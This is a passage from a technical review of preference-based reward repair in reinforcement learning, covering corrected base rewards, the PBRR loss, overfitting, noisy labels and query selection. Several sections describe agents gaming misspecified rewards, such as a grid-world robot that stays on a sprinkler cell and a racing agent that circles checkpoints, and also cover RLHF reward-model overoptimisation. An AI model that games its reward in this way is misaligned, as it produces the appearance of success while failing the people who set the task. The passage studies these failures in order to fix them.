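The main experiment covers eight simulated tasks: the four Meta-World tasks just named, the two walking tasks, and two manipulation tasks in which the robot works from images. Each method ran ten times per task with different random seeds. Another agent trained directly on the ground-truth reward for comparison. The corrected rewards outperformed PEBBLE overall, but the best source depended on the kind of task.

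| Tasks | Best base reward | The other base rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, known positions | GPT-5's code, with the highest success rate and the fastest learning | Handwritten also strong, demonstrations slightly worse |
| Walking | Demonstrations reached a higher return on Quadruped-walk, but varied more between runs | GPT-5's code learned more slowly than handwritten |
| Manipulation, camera images | Demonstrations, close to training on the ground-truth reward | Both ahead of PEBBLE |

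In the image tasks, the reward learned from demonstrations with AIRL leads partly because Cao and colleagues also gave the agent the reward's trained encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. When they gave every other method the same encoder as a control, PEBBLE still did poorly, especially on Sweep-into, so the base reward itself helps. But the handwritten and GPT-5 rewards improved enough to overtake the reward from demonstrations, though it still learned quickly. The number of demonstrations is also uncertain, because the main text gives 100 for the image tasks, while the appendix gives 100 for Button-press and 500 for Sweep-into.

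The summary figures for manipulation measure speed more than final quality. Cao and colleagues compare success rates at the first step where one of the methods has reached 100% in eight of its ten runs. A slower method scores poorly at that step even if it reaches 100% later. They also report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. This prevents a single unusual run from distorting the result, but it also means that two complete failures in ten runs do not lower the score.

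Some of the base rewards may also have needed little correction. In the first version of the paper, agents trained only on the handwritten distances already did well on most of the manipulation tasks, and Cao and colleagues called this reward comparable to the true one. On such tasks, the lead over PEBBLE mostly shows that having a good reward is better than having to learn one, and is weaker evidence that the method repairs a bad reward.

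Base rewards also help methods other than PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues added them to SURF and MRN, two later methods designed to learn from fewer comparisons, and both improved. The first version of their paper also reports a test with PPO, an algorithm that does not reuse old experience. On Sweep-into, the base reward raised PPO's success rate from around 10% to only 20% after three million steps, so a base reward evidently does not make up for a learning algorithm that is badly suited to the task.

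### Removing or reversing the base

The base rewards are not good enough by themselves for door-unlock. Agents trained on one of them without a correction reached a success rate of at most 60%, and the correction raised it to 100%. In the two image tasks, agents trained on the handwritten or GPT-5 reward alone had success rates near 0%, while agents trained on the corrected rewards solved both tasks. The correction has to supply the goal in these tasks, because neither base reward refers to the object's current position. An agent can score well on them by moving its hand to the right places without ever moving the object.

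The opposite test keeps the correction but sets the base reward to zero, which makes the method equivalent to PEBBLE without its exploration phase. On Door-unlock, this did slightly worse than PEBBLE, so splitting the reward into two parts brings no advantage when the base reward is zero.

The most surprising result is that an agent reached 100% with a corrected version of the negated base reward, even though an agent trained on the negated base alone learned nothing useful. Cao and colleagues credit the strong signal that a reversed reward gives the network, which got almost all its rankings right after roughly 500 comparisons.

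Suppose the good reward is r and the base reward is −r. The correction must add 2r to restore r, but it is limited to values between −1 and 1, so it can do this only where r is between −0.5 and 0.5. The exact condition is slightly looser, because adding a constant to every step makes no difference in these tasks. It depends on w, the difference between the highest and lowest values of r among the states that matter. From the worst state to the best, the base falls by w and the correction can rise by at most 2, so their sum can rise by at most 2 − w.

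- If w is at most 1, the correction can restore the good reward completely.
- If w is between 1 and 2, it can restore the right order but not the full differences. At w = 1.5, the best state can be ahead of the worst by at most 0.5 instead of 1.5.
- If w is 2, the correction can at most cancel the base, and above 2 the worst state stays ahead of the best.

The handwritten reward probably meets the first condition, or comes close, because it measures distances in metres on a table-top. Cao and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how they rescale the base reward. They write in the main text that they always divide it by its standard deviation, but the rule in their appendix leaves small base rewards unchanged. Under the main text's rule, behaviours one standard deviation above and below average would be 2 apart, so the correction could make them equal but never reverse their order.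 Near-perfect rankings would then be hard to explain, so the appendix's rule fits the result much better.

The experiment shows that the correction can reverse a small base reward, but not that the method tolerates reversed rewards in general. Ni and colleagues, for example, clip both the base reward and the correction to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If their base reward had the wrong sign and used its whole range, the correction could cancel it but not reverse it.

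A reversed base can slow learning even where the limit is no obstacle. On Door-unlock, the agent with the negated base learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no base. This counts against the idea that the reversed reward gives training a strong start. The agent trains mainly on misleading scores until the network learns to use the negated reward, which takes roughly 30,000 steps in Button-press, and in that time it practises staying away from the object. The negated reward contains as much information as the original, but early in training it leads to worse behaviour than having no base reward.

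### Guiding early behaviour

An experiment in the first version of the paper suggests that this effect on early behaviour can matter more than accuracy. Cao and colleagues split the handwritten reward into the distance from hand to object and the distance from object to goal, and tried each as the base. The hand-to-object distance worked better throughout, and sometimes better than the two together, even though success in these tasks depends on where the object ends up, which would seem to make the object-to-goal distance the better estimate of what the designer wants.

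The likely reason is that the object does not move until the arm touches it. Until then, the distance from object to goal is the same whatever the arm does, so the agent has as little guidance as with a base of zero. The distance from hand to object changes with every movement, so a base that uses it brings the arm into contact with the object. The labeller then sees some clips in which the object moves the right way and others in which it does not. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good base reward covers the part of the task that the robot has to complete first. The correction can supply the rest, as it did in the image version of Sweep-into, where GPT-5's function is useful until contact and misleading afterwards.

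Ni and colleagues also argue that their generated code improves both exploration and label quality. Like Christiano and colleagues, they leave out pairs that the labeller calls incomparable, so an agent that does nothing recognisable wastes questions. A base reward that gets the agent to attempt the task makes more of the answers usable.

Guidance of this kind fails if optimising the base reward doesn't produce useful behaviour. In Walker-walk, an agent that followed GPT-5's reward perfectly at low speeds would stand still. Its segments would all look alike, so no comparison between them could show that walking is better. Soft Actor-Critic reduces this risk because it favours some randomness in the agent's actions, so the agent still takes an occasional clumsy step. Rewards inferred from demonstrations have a milder form of the problem. Cao and colleagues suspect that these rewards keep the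 agent close to what the demonstrator did, which leaves little other behaviour from which to learn the correction.

In their tasks, the agents got past such obstacles within the available budget. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent stays stuck, because nothing leads it away from what the base reward favours. The traffic task carries the same risk. If the agent blocks the ramp in every run, a labeller can say which run is less bad, but the comparisons provide no evidence about merging until at least one run shows it.

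## Overfitting and where the correction may act

A correction term overfits when it matches the recorded comparisons but scores other behaviour wrongly. In the traffic task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit a network with about 160,000 weights to 361 comparisons in the first round. These comparisons cover only 38 runs, because the program pairs each of 19 runs of the current policy with each of 19 runs of the reference policy. With so little data, many different corrections fit the comparisons equally well.

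Suppose the current policy blocks the ramp in all its runs, and a person prefers the reference run every time. A correction that penalises waiting on the ramp fits all 361 answers, but one that penalises fast highway traffic may fit them too, because the highway flows faster while the ramp is blocked. An agent trained with the second correction would learn to slow traffic down.

The correction g can also grow too large. If g ranks every compared pair as the person did, the loss keeps falling as g grows, as in the single comparison worked earlier. The base reward then matters less and less, even for behaviour that nobody compared, and the method approaches full retraining. Inconsistent answers can stop this growth. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three answers, and making g larger raises the loss on at least one of them.

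Reward models without a base reward behave the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies models fitted to graded answers, which use thresholds to separate one grade from the next. The paper proves that rewards and thresholds can grow together until the loss is arbitrarily low, and the rewards did keep growing in its training runs. A penalty on the thresholds kept them stable. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) changes the loss so that its minimum lies at a finite level of confidence. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation. That claims too much, because a finite score can still be wrong, as when a modest penalty on fast traffic teaches the agent the wrong behaviour.

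### The loss in Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). Its loss restricts which behaviours the correction may change. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It sorts all the comparisons collected so far into two sets. In an agreeing pair, the original base reward gives the preferred run the higher return. The remaining pairs are disagreeing pairs. A pair never changes sets, because the base reward is fixed.
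2. It computes the usual cross-entropy loss of the corrected reward over both sets.
3. For each agreeing pair, it squares the total correction of both runs. The average over these pairs is the agreement penalty.
4. For each disagreeing pair, it squares the total correction of the preferred run only. The average over these pairs is the disagreement penalty.
5. It trains a new network to minimise the weighted sum of the three terms.

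As a formula,

Loss = cross-entropy(r₀ + g) + λ₁ · mean over agreeing pairs of [g(preferred)² + g(rejected)²] + λ₂ · mean over disagreeing pairs of [g(preferred)²].

| | Correction to the preferred run | Correction to the rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pair | Penalised | Penalised |
| Disagreeing pair | Penalised | Free |

The agreement penalty is based on the assumption that the base reward scores both runs correctly if it ranks them correctly. This is often reasonable, but wrong scores can also produce a correct ranking. For example, mean speed may rank a smooth run above a jam but overstate how much better it is.

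The disagreement penalty is based on the assumption that a ranking is wrong because the rejected run's score is too high, not because the preferred run's score is too low. Only changes to the preferred run's score add to the penalty, so lowering the rejected run's score fits the human's answer with the least penalty.

Both assumptions can fail, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let the penalties fade. They set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs the base reward ranked correctly, not by the number of rounds. After 100 comparisons, a base reward that ranked 80 pairs correctly has a weight of 0.125, while one that ranked only 2 correctly has a weight of 5. The penalties therefore fade most slowly for the base rewards that fit the assumptions worst. The formula is also undefined if the base reward ranks every pair wrongly, as it might in the first round of the traffic task.

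The strength of the penalties also depends on whether the cross-entropy is summed or averaged over comparisons. The paper prints it as a sum but prints the penalties as averages. If 61 of 361 comparisons agree with the base, the weight is 0.16, shared among the 300 disagreeing pairs. With a summed cross-entropy, the correction to a preferred run could reach about 900 before the penalty balanced the effect of the answers. With an averaged cross-entropy, it would reach about 2.5. The penalties clearly affect the results in the paper's experiments, which suggests that the program uses an average, though returns on a very large scale could also explain this.

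### The A and B example under this loss

In the worked pair from earlier, the base reward gives A a return of 3 and B a return of 1, but the person prefers B. This is a disagreeing pair. Suppose the base has ranked one unrelated pair correctly, so that the weight is 10. The part of the loss that concerns A and B is

log(1 + e^(2 + g(A) − g(B))) + 10 · g(B)².

At the start, the cross-entropy gradient pushes g(A) down and g(B) up with equal strength, 0.88. The penalty limits only the change to B. The two gradients on g(B) cancel when 20 · g(B) equals the predicted chance that the person prefers A, so g(B) never exceeds 0.044 and almost all of the change is to g(A). Once g(A) reaches −2.9, A's corrected return is 0.1, and the predicted chance that the person prefers B is about 71%.

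The formula doesn't stop g(A) from falling further. At −6, the predicted chance is 98% and the loss is still falling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the standard loss's failure to unbounded updates, but their own loss also allows them when they lower a rejected run's reward. In practice, A's correction stays finite because training stops after a set number of passes through the data, and because A may also appear in an agreeing pair, where the penalty applies to it.

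The agent next tries behaviour C, which nobody has compared and which keeps its base return of 2. With an even split, the agent would have copied B instead.

Suppose B is what the reference policy does, and the next comparison is between C and B. If the person prefers C, this becomes the second pair on which the base reward agrees with the person. The weight drops to 5, and g(C) settles at about 0.05, whereas under the standard loss it could keep growing. If the person prefers B, C's return falls below B's, and the agent goes back to B. Either way, the agent has tested C, the next candidate under the base reward, before giving it up.

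### Corrections that cancel within a run

Both penalties apply to the total correction over a run, so a positive change at one step can offset a negative change at another. Suppose the correction adds 5 when a car enters the ramp and subtracts 5 when it merges onto the highway. Apart from the small effect of discounting, a run in which every car merges has a total correction of zero and adds nothing to either penalty.

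The agent can exploit this correction by driving the car onto the ramp and staying there. The car then gains the 5 and never loses it. If the changes cancelled in every possible run, they could not affect which policy is best, but the penalty covers only the runs that people have compared. A penalty on each step's correction would count both changes, but it would also favour small corrections spread over many steps.

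The penalty also cannot distinguish between the two explanations of the blocked ramp. A correction for waiting on the ramp and a correction for fast highway traffic can both be zero on the reference runs while lowering the reward of runs with a blocked ramp. The loss determines which run loses reward, but the network has to learn which steps were at fault from other runs, such as one with fast traffic and a clear ramp.

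### Over-optimistic base rewards

The disagreement penalty suits base rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call overly optimistic, which are at least as high as the ground-truth reward for every transition. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such rewards. Bad behaviour may earn too much because the agent finds a bug that the designer didn't foresee, or because the designer underestimates how small rewards add up, as when a racing agent circles through the same checkpoints to collect points and never finishes.

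The method needs a base reward that overrates a few behaviours relative to the rest and ranks the rest reasonably well. The definition of "overly optimistic" doesn't guarantee this. Adding 100 to the base reward at every step would make almost any reward fit the definition, but would change no comparison between runs of equal length.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for treating rewards that are too high differently from rewards that are too low. It analyses which outputs become more likely during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. An output with too high a reward becomes more likely, while one with too low a reward usually doesn't, which does little damage unless it was the best output. Too low a reward can even help if the output is mediocre. When the initial policy often produces a mediocre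 output, training can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time, and a lower reward steers the policy away.

This result fits PBRR well. In three of its four test tasks, every new policy starts from the weights of the reference policy, so at first it gives high probability to the reference policy's mediocre behaviour. A correction that raised the reward for this behaviour would make it harder for the policy to move away from it. The proofs of Shang and colleagues cover only a simple policy that picks one output for a single prompt and is trained with exact gradients, so they suggest an explanation for runs of 300 steps but don't establish it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues slightly overstate the theory when they write that over-optimistic errors are exactly the harmful ones, because giving the best output too low a reward is also harmful.

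### Removing the penalties

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR's loss by replacing it with the standard cross-entropy loss and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They ran both versions on four tasks: traffic, lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, and a small grid world. In all four, the standard loss gave a lower average return and much less stable results from one round to the next. The averages come from only three runs per task.

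The grid world shows what went wrong. A robot waters tomatoes by visiting their cells, and it gets ground-truth reward only for its first visit to each. One cell contains a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Under the base reward, the robot also gets reward for being in that cell, so a robot trained on it goes there and stays. The reference policy waters only three of the nine tomatoes, but people still prefer its runs to those of a robot that stands at the sprinkler.

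With the standard loss, these answers raise the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The robot then visits the same three tomatoes and ignores those on the other side of the grid. With the penalties, the reward at the sprinkler falls and the other tomatoes keep their base reward, which was already correct, so the robot goes on to look for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the standard loss fails for similar reasons in the larger tasks, where the learned behaviour is harder to interpret.

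They also removed one penalty at a time. In the grid world and the traffic task, either penalty alone worked as well as both. Removing the agreement penalty caused the larger drop in the pandemic task, while removing the disagreement penalty caused the larger drop in the insulin task.

These results complicate the explanation from the grid world. If success depended on lowering only the rejected runs' rewards, removing the disagreement penalty should have hurt performance, but it did not. This may be because the program compares every reference run with 19 runs of the trained policy. If the base reward ranks even one of those pairs correctly, the agreement penalty also applies to the reference run and limits how far its reward can rise.

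The penalty designed for over-optimistic rewards helped most on the insulin task, which is also surprising because the base reward there is not over-optimistic. It weights low cost above the patient's health, so it scores good but expensive treatment too low. The penalty may have helped more by keeping the correction away from the reference policy's behaviour than by identifying the right error.

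PBRR's success comes partly from its loss and partly from how it chooses which runs to compare. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the loss to other methods that correct a base reward, those methods still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic.

### Base rewards that break the assumption

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built three more base rewards to find out what happens when the base is not over-optimistic.

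| Task | Change to the reward | Result with PBRR |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | The usual base reward, with a penalty for visiting three of the nine tomatoes | Close to the best possible in the end, but after more comparisons |
| Traffic | The ground-truth reward without the part that rewards speed | Repaired after one round |
| Pandemic | The ground-truth reward with a penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller | Repaired with fewer comparisons than learning from scratch |

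The grid world result matches the theory's prediction. The base reward keeps the robot away from three tomatoes, and the loss penalizes raising their reward until the weights have become small. PBRR still did better there than the other methods that repair a base reward.

As the paper describes it, the pandemic test satisfies the assumption. If the base reward subtracts less for each critical case than the ground-truth reward does, it is never lower than the ground-truth reward, which is how the paper defines over-optimistic. The evidence on base rewards that score good behaviour too low therefore comes from the grid world, the traffic task and the original insulin task. PBRR worked in all three, so the assumption seems to affect how many comparisons the method needs more than whether it works.

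An uninformative base reward is harder to correct. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the base in the grid world, PBRR did not get close to the best possible result. A random network ranks some pairs correctly by luck, and the agreement penalty then preserves meaningless scores. Cao and colleagues report that their method copes with a random base, which they describe as a random value on the same scale as the correction. If the program draws a new value at every step, the values largely average out over a segment, whereas a random network makes the same errors each time.

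### A repair that stops too early

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which PBRR settles on the wrong behaviour. The agent chooses once from four options, and the reference policy always takes option 3. The numbers below are invented but have the same structure as the paper's example.

| Option | Base reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 (reference policy) | 2 | 2 |
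| 4 | 3 | 3 |

The agent first chooses option 1, which has the highest base reward. A person compares it with option 3 and prefers option 3, so the fit lowers option 1's reward to below 2. The agent then chooses option 4. The person prefers option 4 to option 3, and the base reward already ranks them in that order, so the penalty keeps both corrections near zero. The agent keeps choosing option 4 and never tries option 2, which is the best.

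The paper attributes this to the loss, which discourages further changes once the base reward and the person agree. But the standard loss would not have led the agent to option 2 either. It would have raised the reward for option 4 and lowered it for option 3, since no answer gives information about option 2. The base reward scores the best option too low, and nothing leads the agent to try it. Shang and colleagues single out this error as an exception to their rule that low rewards do little harm.

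The example also shows the limits of a guarantee in the paper. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the answers contain no mistakes and that the comparisons cover all the runs either policy can produce. Option 4 satisfies the guarantee because it is better than option 3.

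### Other ways to restrain the correction

The squared penalty and the tanh limit restrict the size of the correction. Designers can also restrict the network or its training, commonly with weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it for the correction in the traffic task and the grid world, but not in the other two tasks. Weight decay makes extreme scores less likely everywhere, in the preferred run as well as the rejected one.

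*FLoRA* (2025) adapts an existing reward model to new comparisons, and warns that fitting it closely to one part of the state space can make it forget the rest. The method keeps the original model and trains only a small number of additional low-rank parameters. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, for example, a full update changes 65,536 weights, while a rank-4 update has 2,048 parameters. A small update can't memorise as many separate answers, but it can still learn a simple wrong rule, such as a penalty on fast traffic.

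Another option is to stop training early. A fixed number of passes is awkward when the set of comparisons grows every round. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) instead ends each fit when the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. This prevents long stretches of training in which the scores only grow. However, the rule uses only the training loss, so it can't detect a correction that fits the recorded answers for the wrong reason. Comparisons held back from training are a better check if they involve different runs. If the same 38 runs appear on both sides of the split, a network that has memorised them will also do well on the held-back pairs.

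Ensembles reduce errors that depend on a network's random starting weights. If one of three copies gives a strange score to a behaviour that nobody compared, averaging the scores reduces its effect. A more cautious method is to use the lowest score. Neither approach helps when all the copies learn the same mistake from the same answers, as they might if fast traffic and a blocked ramp always occur together.

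The last option concerns what carries over from one round to the next. PBRR starts each fit from fresh weights, so an error learned early from a few answers can't persist in the network. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested related choices on small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions from a much larger reward model that stood in for people, then trained a new reward model from the same starting point.

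Training on the comparisons from all rounds gave far better results than using only the latest round or a sample of constant size. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. These results support keeping old comparisons, but they don't show that fresh weights help, because every version in the study started from the same weights. Cao and colleagues get good results without fresh weights.

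### Wrong answers

A flexible correction can also fit mistaken answers. Cao and colleagues tested this on the button-pressing task with two unreliable scripted labellers. One draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so it mostly errs on close pairs. The other flips the correct answer with a fixed probability of 10% or 15%, however obvious the answer is. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

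| Method | Bradley-Terry answers | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base reward | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten base | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 base | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Base from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The method without a base reward is PEBBLE in the first column and MRN in the other two, and the training times also differ, so comparing the columns can't show how much worse flipped answers are than Bradley-Terry answers. Within each column, all three base rewards helped a great deal. Even so, with the handwritten base, the success rate halved when wrong answers rose from 10% to 15%.

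Flipped answers are especially damaging because they also affect clear cases. A wrong answer adds 4.02 to the loss if one segment's corrected return is higher than the other's by 4, but only 0.80 if it is higher by 0.2. No sensible reward function can fit the wrong answers about clear cases, but a large network can memorise them.

A base reward does not make the fit less sensitive to wrong answers. As the worked pair showed, an answer that contradicts the base changes the correction more than one that confirms it. When the base is good, many of these contradictions can be the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the base ranks 10% of pairs wrongly and the labeller flips 10% of answers at random. The labeller then corrects a wrong base ranking in 9% of all pairs and wrongly contradicts a correct one in another 9%, so half of the contradictions are mistakes. If the labeller flips 15% of answers, that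 share rises to 61%. The more accurate the base reward, the less a single contradiction should count, which is a reason to restrain the correction more strongly.

The base reward probably helps in these tests because it keeps guiding the arm towards the button while the correction is unreliable, and the tanh limits the damage the correction can do at any one step. If the handwritten reward alone was enough to train the agent to press the button, as it was for most of these manipulation tasks in the first version of the paper, a success rate of 46% would mean that the wrong answers made a usable reward worse.

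PBRR's two sets are not equally reliable. With the same 10% error rates, only about 1% of the agreeing pairs are wrong, since the base and the labeller must both make the same mistake. Half of the disagreeing pairs are wrong, and in each of those the loss does not penalize lowering a good run's reward. The agreement penalty can limit the damage if the same run also appears in agreeing pairs.

The penalty can also preserve an error in the base reward. Suppose the base reward ranks A above B, but six of ten people prefer B. The four answers for A count as agreeing pairs, so they add a penalty on changing A. If the program sums the cross-entropy and has no other comparisons, the corrected returns are 2.34 for A and 1.33 for B, so A still ranks first. The effect weakens as agreeing pairs accumulate elsewhere and the weight falls.

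Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noise only in the grid world. Raising their scripted labeller's temperature from 1 to 1.1 had no effect, but doubling it reduced performance. They did not try flipped answers, so their results are little evidence about the effect of mistakes on obvious pairs.

A very large set of comparisons can tolerate a lot of random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew answers from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory was still visible, though it fitted slightly less well. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. A correction fitted to a few hundred comparisons has much less data to average over.

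Averaging helps only if the mistakes are random, and people's answers often differ from the ground-truth reward in a consistent way. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports two datasets of human comparisons for a simulated robot hand, in which 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the ground-truth reward. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. In the 60% dataset, people were probably judging by something the reward did not measure. Cao and colleagues noticed the same in their study with volunteers, where most people preferred the lower-return segment in some pairs because the higher-return one looked clumsy.

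Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz point out in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) that most earlier work on learning from comparisons did not test for labellers' errors. Their method learns what preferred behaviour has in common and rewards the agent for resembling it. It gave more stable results with noisy answers on their benchmarks. It would be a poor fit for the early rounds of PBRR, though, because the preferred runs in those rounds mostly come from the reference policy and the agent would learn to imitate them.

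Methods designed to resist random errors may not help with consistent ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated labellers whose mistakes depend on what they see, such as how similar two behaviours are. In some of these settings, a leading noise-resistant method became much worse, and in most of them a method with no protection against noise did better. Answers from language models showed similar patterns of error. In the traffic task, a labeller who always favours fast-moving traffic would make the same mistake on every blocked ramp. Those answers would agree with mean speed, so the agreement penalty would preserve the error that the correction is supposed to remove.

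## Choosing which pairs people compare

People can judge only a few of the possible pairs. Two hundred stored runs of the traffic task make 19,900 pairs, and the budget may cover a few hundred. When the comparisons are used to correct a base reward, the choice of pairs matters because many would only confirm what the base reward already predicts.

### Selection rules

Most selection rules follow the same procedure. The program forms a pool of candidate pairs, scores each one, sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller, refits the reward model and starts again. The rules differ in how they compute the score.

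Random choice uses no score. The algorithm that Cao and colleagues print works this way.

Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Each model predicts the chance that a person prefers A to B, and the variance of these predictions measures the disagreement. If three models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the variance is 0.107. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero, because the models agree that the two behaviours are about equally good. A simpler rule, entropy sampling, picks the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It ranks these two cases equally, although the person's answer in the second case would be close to random.

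Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward. With an ensemble, it is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. For predictions of 10%, 50% and 90%, the gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. For three predictions of 50%, it is zero. Biyik and Sadigh applied entropy-based selection to whole batches of comparisons in 2018.

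Batches need some care, because the ten highest-scoring pairs may all be nearly the same pair. Designs based on Fisher information avoid this by scoring the batch as a whole. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If x is the list of differences between A's features and B's, the information in a batch is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p) · x xᵀ,

where p is the predicted chance that a person prefers A. The inverse of this matrix approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. A D-optimal design picks the batch with the largest determinant of I, which makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible.

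Suppose the two features are time spent waiting on the ramp and hard braking, and every pair is evenly matched, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Two pairs that differ by 1 in waiting time and not at all in braking give a matrix with 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal. The determinant is 0 because the answers contain no information about braking. One pair for each feature gives 0.25 and 0.25, and the determinant is 0.0625, so the design selects that batch. Entropy sampling would rate the two batches the same.

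### Gains over random choice

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested such rules on reward models for answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The last layer of a neural reward model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so they applied the Fisher formula to those inputs in place of known features. Of the methods they tested, D-optimal selection ranked new answers best and gave the most stable results. It did even better with small batches and frequent refitting. They plot these gains as learning curves but don't report how many comparisons the method saved over random choice. Their labels came from existing reward models, not from people.

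Applying the formula to the last layer treats the rest of the network as fixed, although refitting changes it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on top of it.

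*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from choosing pairs selectively rather than at random in a test on newer language models. It used online direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model directly on fresh comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. Compared with random pairs, this barely changed how often the trained model beat its starting version, and each round took about 20 times as long.

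Selection did prevent some failures. On a harmlessness task, a model with 2 billion parameters lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs, but in none with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

A labeller with a consistent bias makes selection harder. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, add an unknown bias term to the Bradley-Terry formula for answers from a language model, and count only the information that separates the reward from the bias. With one feature for each, and no human answers, this is

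effective information = A − C² / D,

where A is the information about the reward's weight, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how closely the two features vary together in the chosen pairs. Suppose the judge favours fast traffic, and every pair sets a blocked ramp with fast traffic against a clear ramp with slower traffic. The effective information is then zero, because no number of the judge's answers can separate the effect of the ramp from that of the speed.

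On comparisons of chatbot answers, this adjustment reduced the loss from an imperfect policy by 29.1% compared with the same design without the adjustment. This figure does not measure the gain over choosing pairs at random.

### How a fixed base reward changes the scores

All these rules except random choice depend on the model's predictions, and a base reward adds its offset to every prediction. The weight p(1 − p) in the Fisher formula is 0.25 when the predicted gap between two returns is 0, 0.105 when it is 2, and 0.0025 when it is 6. A pair with a gap of 6 under the base reward counts a hundredth as much as an evenly matched pair, even if the base reward's ordering is wrong.

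The weight is so small because it is an average over both possible answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If p is the predicted chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring behaviour, the gradient of the loss has size 1 − p when they choose it and p when they choose the other. The average squared gradient is therefore p(1 − p). At a gap of 6, choosing the lower-scoring behaviour gives a squared gradient of 0.995, but the model predicts that choice only about once in 400 comparisons. If the base has ranked the pair wrongly, the person is likely to make that choice.

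The table shows the average squared gradient if the base sometimes reverses the true order but gets the size of the gap right.

| Predicted gap | Base always right: p(1 − p) | Base reverses one pair in ten | Base reverses every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.163 | 0.685 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.101 | 0.993 |

If the base gets one in ten of the pairs with a gap of 6 wrong, those pairs are worth about forty times what the formula gives. If it gets all of them wrong, they are worth four times as much as evenly matched pairs.

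Returns over a long run can differ by much more than 6. In the earlier illustration, blocking the ramp raised the mean speed by 2.5 metres per second. Over 300 steps, with the 1% discount per step, that adds up to a gap of almost 240, which makes p(1 − p) practically zero. A rule that selects uncertain pairs would therefore skip the comparison that exposes the fault in mean speed. The units also affect which pairs are selected. The pair in the worked example, with returns of 3 and 1, has a weight of 0.105 in metres per second but only 0.0007 in kilometres per hour.

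Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness, because the copies share one base and differ only in their corrections. Suppose three copies estimate g(A) − g(B) at −1, 0 and 1. Without an offset, they predict a 27%, 50% and 73% chance that a person prefers A, with a variance of 0.036. With an offset of 6, they predict 99.3%, 99.8% and 99.9%, and the variance is about 6,000 times smaller, although the copies disagree about the correction as much as before. A program could instead rank pairs by the variance of g(A) − g(B), which the offset doesn't affect. This would still miss errors where all the corrections agree.

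### Behaviour the agent no longer shows

Some rules also favour pairs that have little to do with what the agent is currently learning. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice. In a small test, an agent had to cross a square area to reach a goal. Random choice and ensemble disagreement both drew on all of the agent's stored experience and often picked segments from places the agent no longer visited under its current policy. Answers about those places may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to improve the policy.

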